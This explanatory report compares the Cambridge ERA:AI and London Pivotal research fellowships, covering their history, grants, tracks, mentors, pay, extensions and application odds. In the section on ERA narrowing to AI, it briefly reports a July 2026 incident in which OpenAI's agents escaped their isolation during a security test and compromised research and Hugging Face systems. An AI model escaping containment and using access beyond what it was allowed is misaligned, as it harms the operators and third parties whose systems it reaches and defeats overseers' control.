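# The ERA and Pivotal research fellowships as ways into AI governance

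## How two student programmes on existential risk became AI fellowships, 2021–2026

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship and the Pivotal Research Fellowship are programmes in England that pay people to spend some months on a research project about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). ERA runs the Cambridge fellowship, and Pivotal Research (Pivotal) runs the London one. Fellows work full time, and each has a mentor, an experienced researcher from outside the programme who advises on the project's content. Both fellowships began in 2021 as summer programmes for students who wanted to work on existential risk, and for the first few years AI was only one of the subjects on offer.

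An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, that civilisation collapses for good, or that humanity permanently loses much of its potential. CERI, the Cambridge group from which ERA grew, used much the same wording in 2022. AI governance is research and practice on the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Technical AI governance supplies the tools needed for such rules, such as ways to audit a model or verify how much computing power a company has used. For example, a treaty to limit the computing power that goes into a single model falls under AI governance, while a chip that lets an inspector check compliance falls under technical AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave safely, including by testing them for dangerous abilities and studying their internal workings. ERA's *About the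 Fellowship* lists all three fields as streams of the present programme.

### From CERI to ERA

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021. Its main project was a summer research fellowship. In 2022 the fellowship ran for ten weeks and had 24 places, and more than 60% of the fellows were undergraduates (Shiralkar, *Announcing ERA*, 2022). CERI had encouraged undergraduates to apply so that they could find out whether research suited them.

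CERI published overviews of its streams on climate change, AI safety, nuclear risk and miscellaneous questions, and it also had fellows in biosecurity. *CERI Fellows 2022*, from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes a project in which Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney evaluated existing guidance on DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can use this screening to check what their customers ask for, so that nobody can buy the DNA needed to make smallpox. Both fellows were on the programme's staff a year later.

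In December 2022 the fellowship left CERI, which went back to being a student group, and became a separate non-profit project called Existential Risk Alliance, or ERA. Shiralkar's main reason for the new name was that CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI already existed, and the team was tired of explaining which one it was. When a reader objected that "Cambridge" carried prestige, Shiralkar answered that the new name would allow the team to run a programme elsewhere, although ERA has stayed in Cambridge.

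In its first summer under the new name, ERA still covered every kind of existential risk. It shortened the programme to eight weeks, which ran from 3 July to 25 August 2023. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (Shiralkar, 2023) lists six research managers, who helped fellows with scope, obstacles and career plans. One manager covered AI governance and another technical AI safety, while the other four covered biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and a miscellaneous stream.

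Sources disagree on the number of fellows that year. ERA's own review gives 24 researchers, Shiralkar about 30, and Trinity College, Cambridge (2023), in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, 31. Some fellows took part remotely, so ERA's figure may cover only those who were in Cambridge, although Trinity wrote that all 31 came. Shiralkar expected the total since 2021 to pass 60 by the end of that summer, which implies that the first cohort was small.

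### What ERA learned from the summer of 2023

Gideon Futerman and Shiralkar wrote an unusually frank review of that summer for ERA. The team ran 34 speaker events and four discussion groups over eight weeks. The programme opened with two days of talks, most by CSER researchers, on the history, ethics and methods of existential risk studies. The fellows went to Oxford in the third week. Later speakers included people from DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK Cabinet Office.

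Afterwards the fellows rated the summer out of ten. The mean scores were 8.4 for knowledge gained, 7.1 for research skills and 7.7 for the events. Most complaints were about late organisation. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for how the team organised them.

The schedule may help explain the gap between knowledge and skills. A talk on nuclear strategy can be useful to all the fellows, whatever their projects, but methods are harder to teach to a whole group. Futerman and Shiralkar point out that a project in agent foundations (a mathematical branch of AI safety) and one on treaties against extreme risks call for different skills, and they concede that their attempt at methods training went rather badly. Most of the sessions on method also came in the first week, before many fellows could have known what they needed. From the third week on, the schedule lists one workshop each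 on writing, forecasting and the note-taking program Obsidian. The ratings are consistent with fellows picking up facts from lectures but learning research mainly by doing it, with somebody at hand to correct them. However, the ratings would look much the same if eight weeks were long enough to learn a field's main ideas but too short to become a noticeably better researcher under any teaching.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. ERA was surveying people it had just paid and housed. The fellows judged their own progress, with no test and no comparison group. Futerman and Shiralkar expected some bias because fellows would remember the beginning and end best, and claimed only "some signal within the noise". The difference between the two scores is probably more reliable than either score alone, because a fellow who felt generous would have given higher scores on both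 questions.

Some older evidence points the same way. In 2022 the fellows of CERI, its Swiss counterpart CHERI and a similar programme at Stanford answered the same questions at the start and end of the summer. They named learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the programme, yet they felt no more comfortable about taking on a large research project at the end than at the start. They rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 on average, where 5 meant equal to what an academic internship of the same length would have given them. Only about half of the final responses could be matched to initial ones, so this is weak support, but it comes from a different year and from three programmes.

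The 2023 calendar offered little on AI governance. ERA listed two of the events under that topic, a session with Michael Aird of the think tank Rethink Priorities and a conversation with Sébastien Krier of DeepMind. It listed a talk by Matthijs Maas on whether to pause AI under AI in general.

### Why ERA narrowed to AI

In 2024 ERA limited its fellowship to work on AI. A former member of staff publicly asked why ERA was now excluding biological and nuclear risk, when it had already recognised the importance of AI in 2023. ERA's organisers replied that Cambridge had exceptional people in the field, including at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and an AI safety laboratory in the engineering department, and that an AI safety group shared ERA's office. They gave more weight to the record of their former fellows in AI safety and governance, who had gone on to do significant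 research and build careers. Four of the six alumni whose stories ERA had recently published were working on AI. The organisers added that the decision was not a judgement on the importance of other risks.

Neither argument is strong. The Cambridge institutions were also there in 2023, so they cannot explain a change in 2024. ERA warned when it published the six stories that they were not a representative sample. All four of the AI projects in them dealt with governance questions: a role for the United Nations, protest movements, state surveillance, and how an AI system might carry out a cyberattack. The former staff member, who had managed the AI governance fellows, replied that those fellows were older, more experienced and more numerous than the others, and that jobs in AI had multiplied that year. A former manager of the climate stream added that ERA had only ever had seven climate fellows,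 and that the five from the previous summer had barely had time to find work.

The same critic said that AI had more jobs for junior people than nuclear or climate risk did, which seems a better argument for the change than ERA's own.

ERA could place its fellows more easily if it kept to AI. But the critic thought many AI fellows might have found those jobs anyway, and that the programme might have made more difference to fellows who arrived with no background in existential risk. On balance, the critic tentatively supported the switch.

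Timing surely mattered too. A 2023 fellow recalled that the UK announced its AI summit, an industry body for frontier AI was launched and the US Senate held hearings, all making headlines during the eight weeks in Cambridge. More recently, ERA has argued for the subject on similar grounds of urgency. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, it describes the next two to three years as possibly critical. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal security test with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation, reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

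The fellowship also stopped running only in summer. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* lists an eight-week cohort from 2 February to 27 March 2026, with tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. ERA kept those tracks for the summer cohort, from 6 July to 11 September, but returned to the ten-week length it had used in 2022. The next cohort, also ten weeks long, starts on 18 January 2027.

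### From Switzerland to London

Pivotal has a similar history, but it moved to another country partway through. It started as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.) CHERI's first fellowship, in 2021, was mainly for students with a tie to Switzerland. The 2022 fellowship had 21 participants, who met for an opening week and a closing weekend and could work from anywhere the rest of the time. For 2023, CHERI ran the programme in Geneva for eight weeks and looked especially for people interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organisations there.

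In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved its fourth fellowship to London. The organisers said they changed the name because their work was no longer limited to Switzerland. They moved the fellowship because Switzerland had few people working on global catastrophic risks, a broader term than existential risk that includes disasters humanity would survive. They had found that a fellowship alone could not build a community of such people, since it runs for one season and then most of the fellows leave. In London they could place fellows at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where other AI safety groups already worked. Access to mentors was a minor consideration, because they expected most mentoring to happen online wherever the fellows were.

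The move brought the two programmes closer geographically and through their staff. Tilman Räuker, who had managed ERA's technical AI safety fellows in 2023, became co-director of Pivotal alongside Tobias Häberli, previously CHERI's programme director.

Pivotal Research's summer 2024 fellowship lasted nine weeks and had 15 fellows: seven in AI governance, six in technical AI safety and two in biosecurity. They rated its overall value at 9.17 out of 10, a figure that calls for the same caution as ERA's and comes from an even smaller group. The first winter cohort ran from 3 February to 4 April 2025, and Pivotal has run two AI cohorts a year since then. It told applicants for summer 2026 to expect about 25 peers. The January 2027 cohort will last at least 15 weeks, according to a post by Tobias Häberli.

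Pivotal narrowed to AI gradually. Biosecurity was still a separate subject in the winter of 2025, but by that summer Pivotal offered it only as "AI-Bio", the overlap between AI and biology. There was little left to cut, since 13 of the 15 fellows in 2024 already worked on AI. Unlike ERA, Pivotal does not seem to have argued publicly for this step. Tobias Häberli, Tilman Räuker and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving a reason in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, where they write that AI may be the most consequential technology humanity builds, and that the outcome depends largely on how many talented people work on it seriously.

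### The grants behind both programmes

Both fellowships have relied on the same large funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It began supporting the Cambridge programme in March 2022, when it was looking for outreach projects that would draw more people into work on the long-term future. It described its 2023 grant to ERA as support for students researching existential risks in general, and its 2024 grant as support for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI. The latest and largest grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, covers two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. The descriptions of grants to the Swiss programme hardly changed. Open Philanthropy supported CHERI's students in researching global catastrophic risks, and it described its support for Pivotal's in the same way in 2024.

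Several amounts changed after publication. Open Philanthropy first listed ERA's 2023 grant as £815,760, then lowered it to £661,720 in April 2025 without giving a reason. Good Ventures, the foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the 2024 grant as £809,000, worth $1,015,101 at the time, in its entry *Existential Risk Alliance*. Open Philanthropy lists the same £809,000 but only $832,814. That dollar figure is 18% lower, close to the 19% reduction in the 2023 grant, so the most likely explanation is that the 2024 grant was also reduced and only the dollar figure was corrected. Money that ERA had not spent could account for both reductions, but that is a guess.

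Pivotal's November 2024 grant, by contrast, increased from £663,000 in Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Research Fellowships* to £686,000 in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships*. The Good Ventures entry still shows the old dollar amount at the top, which makes it more plausible that a correction to ERA's grant was also left unfinished.

| Awarded | Recipient | First figure | Revised figure | Source |
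|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2023 | ERA | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | CHERI | $286,500 (two grants) | | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | ERA | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | $832,814 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | Pivotal | CHF 354,860 ($395,608) | | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | Pivotal | £663,000 ($836,507) | £686,000 ($866,446) | Good Ventures |
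| 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | | Open Philanthropy |

According to the latest figures, these grants total about $4.5 million for the Cambridge programme and $1.5 million for the Swiss and London one. The Cambridge total is probably a little low, because according to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy's support for CERI had reached nearly $750,000 by July 2022, about $240,000 more than its March 2022 grant.

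### Separate fellowships for biosecurity

Both organisations had sidelined biosecurity, but it returned as a separate programme, first at ERA, in partnership with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes eight weeks of full-time research, through technical or policy projects, on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. The first cohort was for winter 2026. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* says a second cohort, lasting ten weeks, began on 6 July 2026. ERA's summer AI fellowship began the same day.

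Pivotal announced its Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for 3 August to 2 October 2026, also at LISA. The organisers distinguish biodefense from the wider field of biosecurity, which often emphasises prevention, such as safer laboratories and control over who can obtain pathogens. Biodefense protects people once prevention has failed, through outbreak detection, protective equipment, cleaner air in buildings and medical countermeasures. Projects need not involve AI, but Pivotal created the fellowship partly because it expects advances in AI to raise biological risk in the near future. The organisers also thought that their model for AI fellowships would work for biodefense, and that so few people worked in the field that a single cohort could make a difference. Pivotal had two biosecurity fellows in 2024 and planned to have at least 20 fellows in this programme.

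## Tracks, mentors, pay and extensions in the two fellowships

The two AI fellowships cover almost the same subjects now that biosecurity has its own programmes. They differ more in how fellows get mentors, and from January 2027 they will also differ a good deal in length.

### Three tracks in Cambridge and four areas in London

In its governance track, ERA wants research on international cooperation, regulation in the most important jurisdictions and how AI companies govern themselves. Shefali Agrawal, a fellow in an earlier cohort, worked on the US government's "surge capacity" for AI security, meaning its ability to bring in many specialists at short notice. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists the project under AI governance. Such work requires knowledge of hiring rules, budgets and how agencies divide their work, but probably doesn't require running any models.

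A project in technical AI governance starts with something that a regulator needs to find out or check. One of ERA's example questions is how chip makers and companies that rent out computing power could let outsiders verify a claim without exposing private data. A fellow working on this needs to understand the hardware, what an inspector would want to know, and what a company would refuse to show.

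Fellows in technical AI safety study the models themselves. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a project by Zoe Tzifa-Kratira on how well leading models keep secrets. The project tests for goals hidden in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. It measures how models behave, and a policymaker could use the result even if the fellow doesn't recommend a law.

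The tracks overlap. Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni, a summer 2026 fellow in technical AI governance, studied how misalignment builds up when several AI systems work together, which sounds more like technical safety. Chris Leong, a technical governance fellow in an earlier cohort, had a project called "The Case for Wise AI Advisors", which sounds closer to philosophy. Someone with a half-technical idea probably doesn't need to worry much about choosing the wrong track.

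Häberli and Tilman Räuker (2025), in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, listed Pivotal's areas as technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap between AI and biology. The first three correspond to ERA's tracks. For summer 2026, Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026) also mentions narrower interests, including corporate governance and AI agents.

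### Admission first or mentor first

ERA selects fellows through short essays and interviews. It helps them develop their project ideas and matches them with mentors only after making offers. For the January 2027 cohort, ERA planned to hold the last interviews in early October, which left about three months to settle projects and find mentors before the start on 18 January.

Until 2025, Pivotal also chose its fellows before matching them with mentors. *Applications Open* (Häberli and Tilman Räuker, 2025), the call for that summer's cohort, announced a "mentor-first" model. Pivotal now publishes a list of experienced researchers and their research directions before anyone applies. Applicants answer separate questions for each mentor they choose, and shortlisted applicants later do a task specific to that mentor. Anyone who receives an offer therefore already knows who their mentor will be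 and roughly what their project will cover. For summer 2026, Pivotal promised decisions by 22 May and started the fellowship on 29 June, which would have left only about five weeks to find mentors for about 25 people.

ERA's order suits a civil servant who knows how regulators work but has read little about AI, because she does not have to know who works on what or which questions are still open. ERA says the fellowship is especially valuable for professionals from policy and law, among others, and its staff can help her find a project that uses what she already knows. But she has to accept the place before she knows who will advise her. The best person for her project may be busy that season, and a mentor who joins late may care less about a question that somebody else thought of. If she is still undecided in January, she will also spend part of the ten-week fellowship choosing a project.

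At Pivotal, the same applicant would have to choose between, say, export controls and the strategies of middle powers before she had a good reason to prefer one. She might pick a mentor with many stronger applicants and miss one who would have taken her, although applying to several mentors reduces that risk. She would also have less freedom to pursue her own idea. In return, she would get a mentor who already works on the subject and had a say in choosing her. The mentor's experience should lead to better advice, and having helped choose her gives the mentor a reason to want the project to succeed.

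The mentor-first order can also help an outsider with an unusual skill. Häberli and colleagues write that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background. For example, one mentor on Pivotal's winter 2026 list offered projects on Chinese AI governance. An applicant who reads Chinese and knows how China's ministries work might well have been chosen over people with much more experience in AI.

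Häberli and Räuker themselves suggested ERA to people who would rather be matched with a mentor. That seems right for someone who is new to governance and has no research question yet. An applicant who badly wants to do two or three of the projects on the list has a better reason to choose Pivotal. The list is useful to read either way, since it shows what people in the field are working on.

ERA advertises the freedom that its order allows by quoting Carson Ezell, a 2024 fellow, who praised the chance to explore his own ideas openly and autonomously with plenty of support. ERA chose the quotation, and a fellow who arrived without ideas would be a harder test of this model than one who, like Ezell, already had some.

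### Who the mentors are

Pivotal's list for winter 2026 had 20 entries when applications opened, and about nine of them dealt with governance or technical governance. Häberli and Räuker gave these names and topics:

| Mentor | Employer | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Kembery | Safe AI Forum | International coordination on AI risks |
| Emmie Hine | Safe AI Forum | Chinese AI governance |
| Erich Grunewald | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Effects of US export controls |
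| Oscar Delaney | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Geopolitical power and superintelligence |
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Technical scoping for a global AI project |
| Ben Bucknall | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Guarantees that a model is authentic |
| Max Reddel | Centre for Future Generations | Strategies for middle powers |
| Noam Kolt | Hebrew University | Legal safety evaluations |
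| Jonathan Happel | TamperSec | Governance through hardware |

Most of these topics are about relations between states. Only Kolt's is plainly about law, and none is about how a particular regulator should write or enforce its rules. An applicant interested in domestic regulation therefore had less to choose from that winter. The list changes with every cohort. For summer 2026, Opportunities for Youth names as mentors Jide Alaga of Google DeepMind and Cozmin Ududec, who leads work on the science of evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Häberli and colleagues add that some of that summer's mentors came from GovAI, a research organisation that also runs fellowships.

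ERA names the employers of its current mentors but not the mentors themselves. The employers include the University of Cambridge, the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, the think tank RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. ERA's *2024 Mentors* names mentors from 2023 and 2024. They include Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who studies how tort law could reduce AI risks; Alan Chan, then at GovAI, who worked on the governance of AI agents and mentored in both years; and Robert Thomas, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Navy's 7th Fleet. These lists show the kind of person ERA can attract, but ERA warns that its mentors differ for each cohort, so applicants should not expect anyone in particular.

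The two programmes probably compete for some of the same people. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the technical safety organisation Timaeus, mentored for ERA in 2024 and was on Pivotal's mentor list for winter 2026.

### A fellow's week

At Pivotal, a fellow meets one to one with their mentor every week of the nine-week programme. A Pivotal research manager also helps the fellow with planning each week. This division makes sense because a mentor who gives an hour a week, such as an export-control specialist, should not have to spend it on the fellow's timetable.

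Fellows spend the rest of the week mostly working independently at LISA, alongside others with related projects. There are also workshops and Q&As with experts. Pivotal provides lunch and dinner on weekdays, and it allows remote participation only in exceptional circumstances. Most fellows finish with a paper or a policy brief, and they keep ownership of their research.

Fellows have their own desks at ERA's office in Cambridge. ERA promises close work with a mentor but does not say how often fellows and mentors meet. It usually holds more than 30 events during a fellowship, or about three a week, and a community health manager organises weekly social events.

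ERA has seven research managers for the AI fellowship, up from two in 2023. Jacob Davies, who covers technical AI governance, is a former ERA fellow who has studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. David Williams-King, one of the managers for technical safety, has a doctorate in cybersecurity and worked with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The research manager matters even more at ERA than at Pivotal, because an ERA fellow may need help with the research question before being matched with a mentor.

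In a statement of values for new arrivals, ERA also asks fellows to keep their mentors so well informed that no mentor has to chase them for an update. It wants fellows to be about twice as open with their research managers as they would normally be, and to make reversible decisions "in hours, not weeks". It also warns against burnout and says that it celebrates people who admit they need a rest. The advice to move fast with a rough plan suits an experiment that a fellow can run again the next day better than a governance project that depends on interviews with officials, who may agree to talk only once.

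### Pay, housing and visas

ERA pays every fellow in the January 2027 cohort £10,000 for ten weeks. In summer 2026, Pivotal paid Fellows £6,000 and Senior Fellows £8,000, plus £2,000 towards housing for anyone who did not already live in London. The table also includes ERA's winter 2026 terms, as given in Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. The weekly amounts are total pay divided by the number of weeks, before any tax.

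| Cohort | Stipend or salary | Weeks | Per week | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, winter 2026 | £5,250 (£34,125 a year, pro rata) | 8 | £656 | Free accommodation |
| ERA, January 2027 | £10,000 | 10 | £1,000 | Not in the fellowship terms |
| Pivotal Fellow, summer 2026 | £6,000 | 9 | £667 | £2,000, or £222 a week |
| Pivotal Senior Fellow, summer 2026 | £8,000 | 9 | £889 | £2,000, or £222 a week |

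Including £2,000 for housing, a Pivotal Fellow from outside London received £889 a week and a Senior Fellow £1,111. Only the Senior Fellow received more per week than an ERA fellow will in January, and renting a room in London for nine weeks is expensive. Fellows who already live in London do not get the housing money, but they may not need it.

It is unclear whether ERA still houses its fellows. In August 2026, ERA stated on its home page that it would cover lodging for the fellowship starting in January 2027. But when it opened applications on 31 August, it offered the £10,000 stipend, visa support, meals during working hours and travel expenses, and did not mention accommodation. Its fellowship page had the same list in December. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), an independent guide from November, lists meals, transport, visas and research expenses, but not lodging.

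ERA most likely replaced free rooms with higher pay and had not yet updated its home page. If so, fellows gained £344 a week in cash but lost their accommodation. Fellows who pay more than that for a room are worse off than under the old terms, even though the stipend is more than 50% higher, while those who pay less are better off. Anyone this affects would do well to ask ERA before accepting a place.

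ERA's offer is clearer on visas. ERA lists visa support among its benefits and promises on its home page to cover visas and transport, though "support" could still mean anything from paying a fee to writing a letter. Häberli and colleagues do not list any help with visas in Pivotal's summer 2026 call, although Pivotal recruits abroad and pays for travel. For the previous cohort, Harvard FAS Career Services advertised support for travel from the United States. Applicants from abroad should therefore ask Pivotal which visa its fellows use, and who pays for it, before planning around a start date.

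Both programmes also pay for computing. Pivotal offered at least £2,500 per fellow in winter 2026, while ERA promises a "generous" budget without giving a figure. The computing budget matters far more to fellows testing models than to most fellows writing about treaties.

### Extensions and Pivotal's longer format

Both fellowships last nine or ten weeks, and both programmes fund some fellows to continue their research afterwards. ERA offers its top fellows full-time, funded positions as Research Scholars for six months or more. Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace for strong projects, and most fellows who apply get it. With a six-month extension, either fellowship lasts about eight months in total.

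ERA describes its extensions as a reward for the best fellows, and Pivotal describes them as support for the best projects. In practice, both may favor mostly the same people, since a strong fellow usually has a strong project. A newcomer who spends most of the first ten weeks learning the field could struggle to get an extension from either program, having little to show when staff decide. ERA may also give extra money in special cases to help a fellow change careers, which could matter more to a newcomer than another six months of research.

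Pivotal is lengthening its fellowship from nine weeks of funded, full-time research to more than 15. Its next cohort starts on 18 January 2027, the same day as ERA's, and will work until at least the end of April, while ERA's fellows finish on 26 March.

The fellowship probably moved from nine weeks to 15 in large part because the extensions were popular. By April 2026, Häberli and colleagues were calling them a substantial part of what the fellowship offers. If most fellows who want more time will get it, it makes sense to give everyone more time from the start. Under the nine-week format, fellows had to choose a project small enough to finish without an extension, then find a way to enlarge it if they got one. With 15 weeks, they can plan one larger project and don't have to make a case for more funding halfway through.

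Governance projects may gain the most from the extra time, because officials and company staff can take weeks to answer an interview request, and a draft improves when people who know the subject have time to comment. More time might also help fellows improve their research skills, the weak point of ERA's summer 2023 fellowship.

The longer fellowship will also be harder for some applicants to attend. An employer who would agree to two months of leave may not agree to nearly four. If Pivotal kept the new length for its summer cohorts, many students could no longer fit the fellowship into a summer break.

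## Applying, and the other routes in the UK

Any adult can apply to either fellowship, with or without a degree, and the first stage takes an evening at most. After that, both programmes become very selective.

### From the form to an offer

ERA's application starts with a form of mostly short essay questions, which should take about two hours. ERA invites roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview. It then gives those it likes best a shorter second interview and contacts their references. For the January 2027 cohort, applications were open for only two weeks, from 31 August to 13 September. ERA encouraged people to apply early because it would make offers as soon as it found suitable candidates. But it planned the first interviews for late September, after the deadline, so applying in the first few days may not have helped much.

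ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* names "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility" as the qualities ERA values most, so applicants should show how they reached a view and how sure they are of it. Someone arguing for export controls on chips, for example, would probably do better to point out the weakest step in the argument than to sound certain throughout. Research experience helps, but ERA does not require it.

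The personal blog post *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a successful application to an earlier ERA round. In the first interview, applicants saw a prompt, had 30 seconds to think and then recorded an answer of up to five minutes. The second was an hour with a researcher from a policy institute, who asked difficult, abstract questions about AI safety and existential risk. The whole process took 3.5 hours, compared with 22 for MATS, a larger research programme that turned yeedrag down. ERA now describes the second interview as the shorter one, so it has probably changed the format.

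Pivotal's process has more stages. Applicants fill in a general form and answer the questions for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants record a video interview, which takes less than ten minutes according to Opportunities for Youth, then do the mentor's work task and have a personal interview. Pivotal shortened the written part in April 2026. Häberli and colleagues expected the main form to take most people under an hour and each mentor's section to take 15 to 30 minutes, compared with up to 90 previously.

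### How many get in

Pivotal estimated its acceptance rate at about 3.5% in November 2025 and described it as "typically around 3%" in April 2026. At 3%, a cohort of 25 means more than 800 applicants.

ERA planned to take 30 to 35 fellows for January 2027, with 8 to 12 in each track, but its FAQ gives no acceptance rate. The only figures come from yeedrag, who believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% got an offer. That would mean about a third of those who reached the final interview got an offer. The 20% matches what ERA says about its first interviews, which makes the other two figures a little more credible, but they are still one person's recollection. If the 1% also held for January 2027, more than 3,000 people applied.

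*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, an outside guide, puts the acceptance rate for full-time, paid fellowships at 3–10%. It suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical successful applicant has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or something equivalent. That is the wrong standard for people applying in governance. Pivotal has accepted first-year undergraduates and experienced professionals without a degree.

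### Pivotal's sum

Is a 3% chance worth an evening? Pivotal tried to answer this with a small expected-value model in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* (2025). An expected value is the average result of a bet if one could make it many times. With shorter names for the terms, the formula is:

EV = p × (F + B − I) + V − C

p is the applicant's chance of getting in. F is the financial value of the fellowship: the stipend plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. B is the value of all other benefits, including contacts, mentoring and the good that the fellow's work might do. I is the income the applicant would give up. F, B and I count only if Pivotal makes an offer, so the formula multiplies them by p. V is the value of what an applicant learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. C is the cost of the time spent applying, which is the number of hours times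 what an hour is worth to the applicant.

Pivotal gives two fictional examples. An undergraduate thinks she has a 2% chance and would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. An early-career professional thinks he has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000. The last row of the table shows each result if B is zero.

| | Undergraduate, 4 hours | Professional, 3 hours | Professional, 2 hours | Professional as Senior Fellow, 3 hours |
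|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (p) | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Financial value (F) | £7,500 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
| Other benefits (B) | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up (I) | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of time (C) | £80 | £180 | £120 | £180 |
| **Expected value** | **+£180** | **−£20** | **+£40** | **+£180** |
| Expected value if B = 0 | +£20 | −£1,020 | −£960 | −£820 |

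For the undergraduate, the calculation is 0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180. The other benefits, which she can only guess at, account for £160 of this. Without them she would still come out £20 ahead, because she gives up so little income.

The professional's result depends entirely on the guessed value of the other benefits. He breaks even if he values them at £10,200 with a three-hour application, or £9,600 with a two-hour one, and nobody can value a network of contacts that precisely. His main difficulty is that he barely wants the fellowship. Even if he were certain of a place, he would be only £1,500 better off than in his job, before counting the time spent applying. Someone in his position should first decide whether he would accept an offer. If he clearly would, he has probably set B too low.

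The model's estimate of the good a fellow does may also be too high. Pivotal suggests that people who think AI safety is the world's most pressing problem might value contributing to it at tens of thousands of "moral pounds". But if Pivotal rejects one applicant, somebody else takes the place and does research too. The benefit to the world of choosing one applicant over the other is only the difference between their contributions, which may be small if both are close to the borderline.

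### A discouraged applicant's objections

One reader who was discouraged by low acceptance rates thought Pivotal had understated the case against applying, and a member of its team replied.

The reader expected a number of exceptional applicants to be likely to get in and most of the others to have almost no chance. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 30 places and that 100 strong applicants take 27 of them. Each strong applicant then has a 27% chance, and everybody else about 0.3%. Pivotal's undergraduate needs at least 0.56% to break even, so she should apply only if she is in the first group. Pivotal replied that the standard for the last person admitted had probably stayed about the same for two years, because programmes had grown along with interest. Its own intake rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. That is some comfort to people who worry that they are too late, but it doesn't tell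 them which group they are in. Pivotal's best suggestion is to check whether any past fellows had a similar background.

The reader was also already making as many applications as they had energy for. Applying to Pivotal would replace another application, perhaps one with better odds and a better chance of an interview, which teaches an applicant more than a form rejection does. Pivotal replied that people can include this in the value they put on their time, but that what they would otherwise do during the fellowship matters much more, since the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application. The expected difference is smaller, because applicants spend those hours only if accepted. At a 3% chance of acceptance, nine full-time weeks count as about 11 expected hours, compared with three for the application.

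Pivotal also accepted the reader's point that anyone who counts the fellowship's contacts and training should subtract what their current job offers of the same kind. For the professional whose application takes two hours, £500 of such benefits from their current job is enough to make the result negative.

Finally, the reader pointed out that rejections are demoralising. Pivotal suggested that people who hate applying should value their time more highly, say at £200 an hour. This accounts for the unpleasantness of filling in forms, but the disappointment of a rejection doesn't depend on how long the form took, so it would be better to subtract it separately. The undergraduate should still apply unless she would pay more than about £184 to avoid a rejection. For the professional with a two-hour application, the limit is about £44.

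For most students, applying makes sense if they have any realistic chance, and people with good jobs should keep the application short. Pivotal seems to have reached the second conclusion too. It says it learned from the model how much application time matters, and it shortened the form soon afterwards.

### Courses and part-time research

Someone who has read little about AI governance will benefit more from starting with a course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, teaches free online courses to small groups. Its governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. It is meant for engineers curious about policy, professionals from fields such as law and diplomacy, and people deciding what to do next. Many of its examples are American, so a student who wants to work on British regulation will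 need to read further. BlueDot Impact recommends that people new to AI risk start with its 25-hour course *AGI Strategy*.

A course can show whether somebody likes the subject, but not whether they like research. They can find that out in a part-time programme with a mentor, without leaving a job or interrupting a degree. Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce is probably the closest fit for an experienced lawyer or civil servant. Smith (2026), in *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort*, describes it as a programme for senior or mid-career professionals, who work in small teams on policy research. It takes eight hours a week and is unpaid.

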